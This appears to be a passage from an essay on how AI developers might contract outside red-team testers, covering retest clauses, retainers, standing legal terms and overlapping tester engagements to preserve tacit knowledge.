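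A retest clause would reserve two days for the tester to attack the repaired model, similar to the retest that the payment card rules require after a penetration test. The fee should be the same whether or not the attack succeeds. Timing is the main difficulty, because developers often finish their fixes just before launch. The clause could let the tester use the released product if the repaired version isn't ready sooner. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The assessor could confirm the repair at the end of that period.

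Retainers are more expensive, and their benefit is less certain. Half a day a month is enough to try some old attacks on an updated model, and the regular contact would make it easier to bring the tester back. A retainer might also help with confidentiality, since OpenAI's published terms would apparently let a chemist on retainer keep working with her old notes. But the arrangement should leave her free to test for other companies, so that the developer isn't also paying her to stay quiet.

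Even without a retainer, a developer and a tester can keep signed legal terms in place between jobs, so that they only have to agree on the dates and scope of the next test. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contract templates and a named contact at the developer to reduce the work of setting up an assessment. When a tester has three working days with a new model, a day of paperwork takes up a third of that time.

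Overlap is the best of these measures for tacit knowledge, because the new tester can watch the previous one choose the next prompt and ask why they chose it. The developer has to plan ahead and invite the first tester before the second engagement begins. With embedded teams, the developer could stagger the end dates so that two of six people stay for the first month of the next assessment. OpenAI could try this with Transluce, whose pilot should finish in mid-January, shortly before the follow-up that both sides intend.
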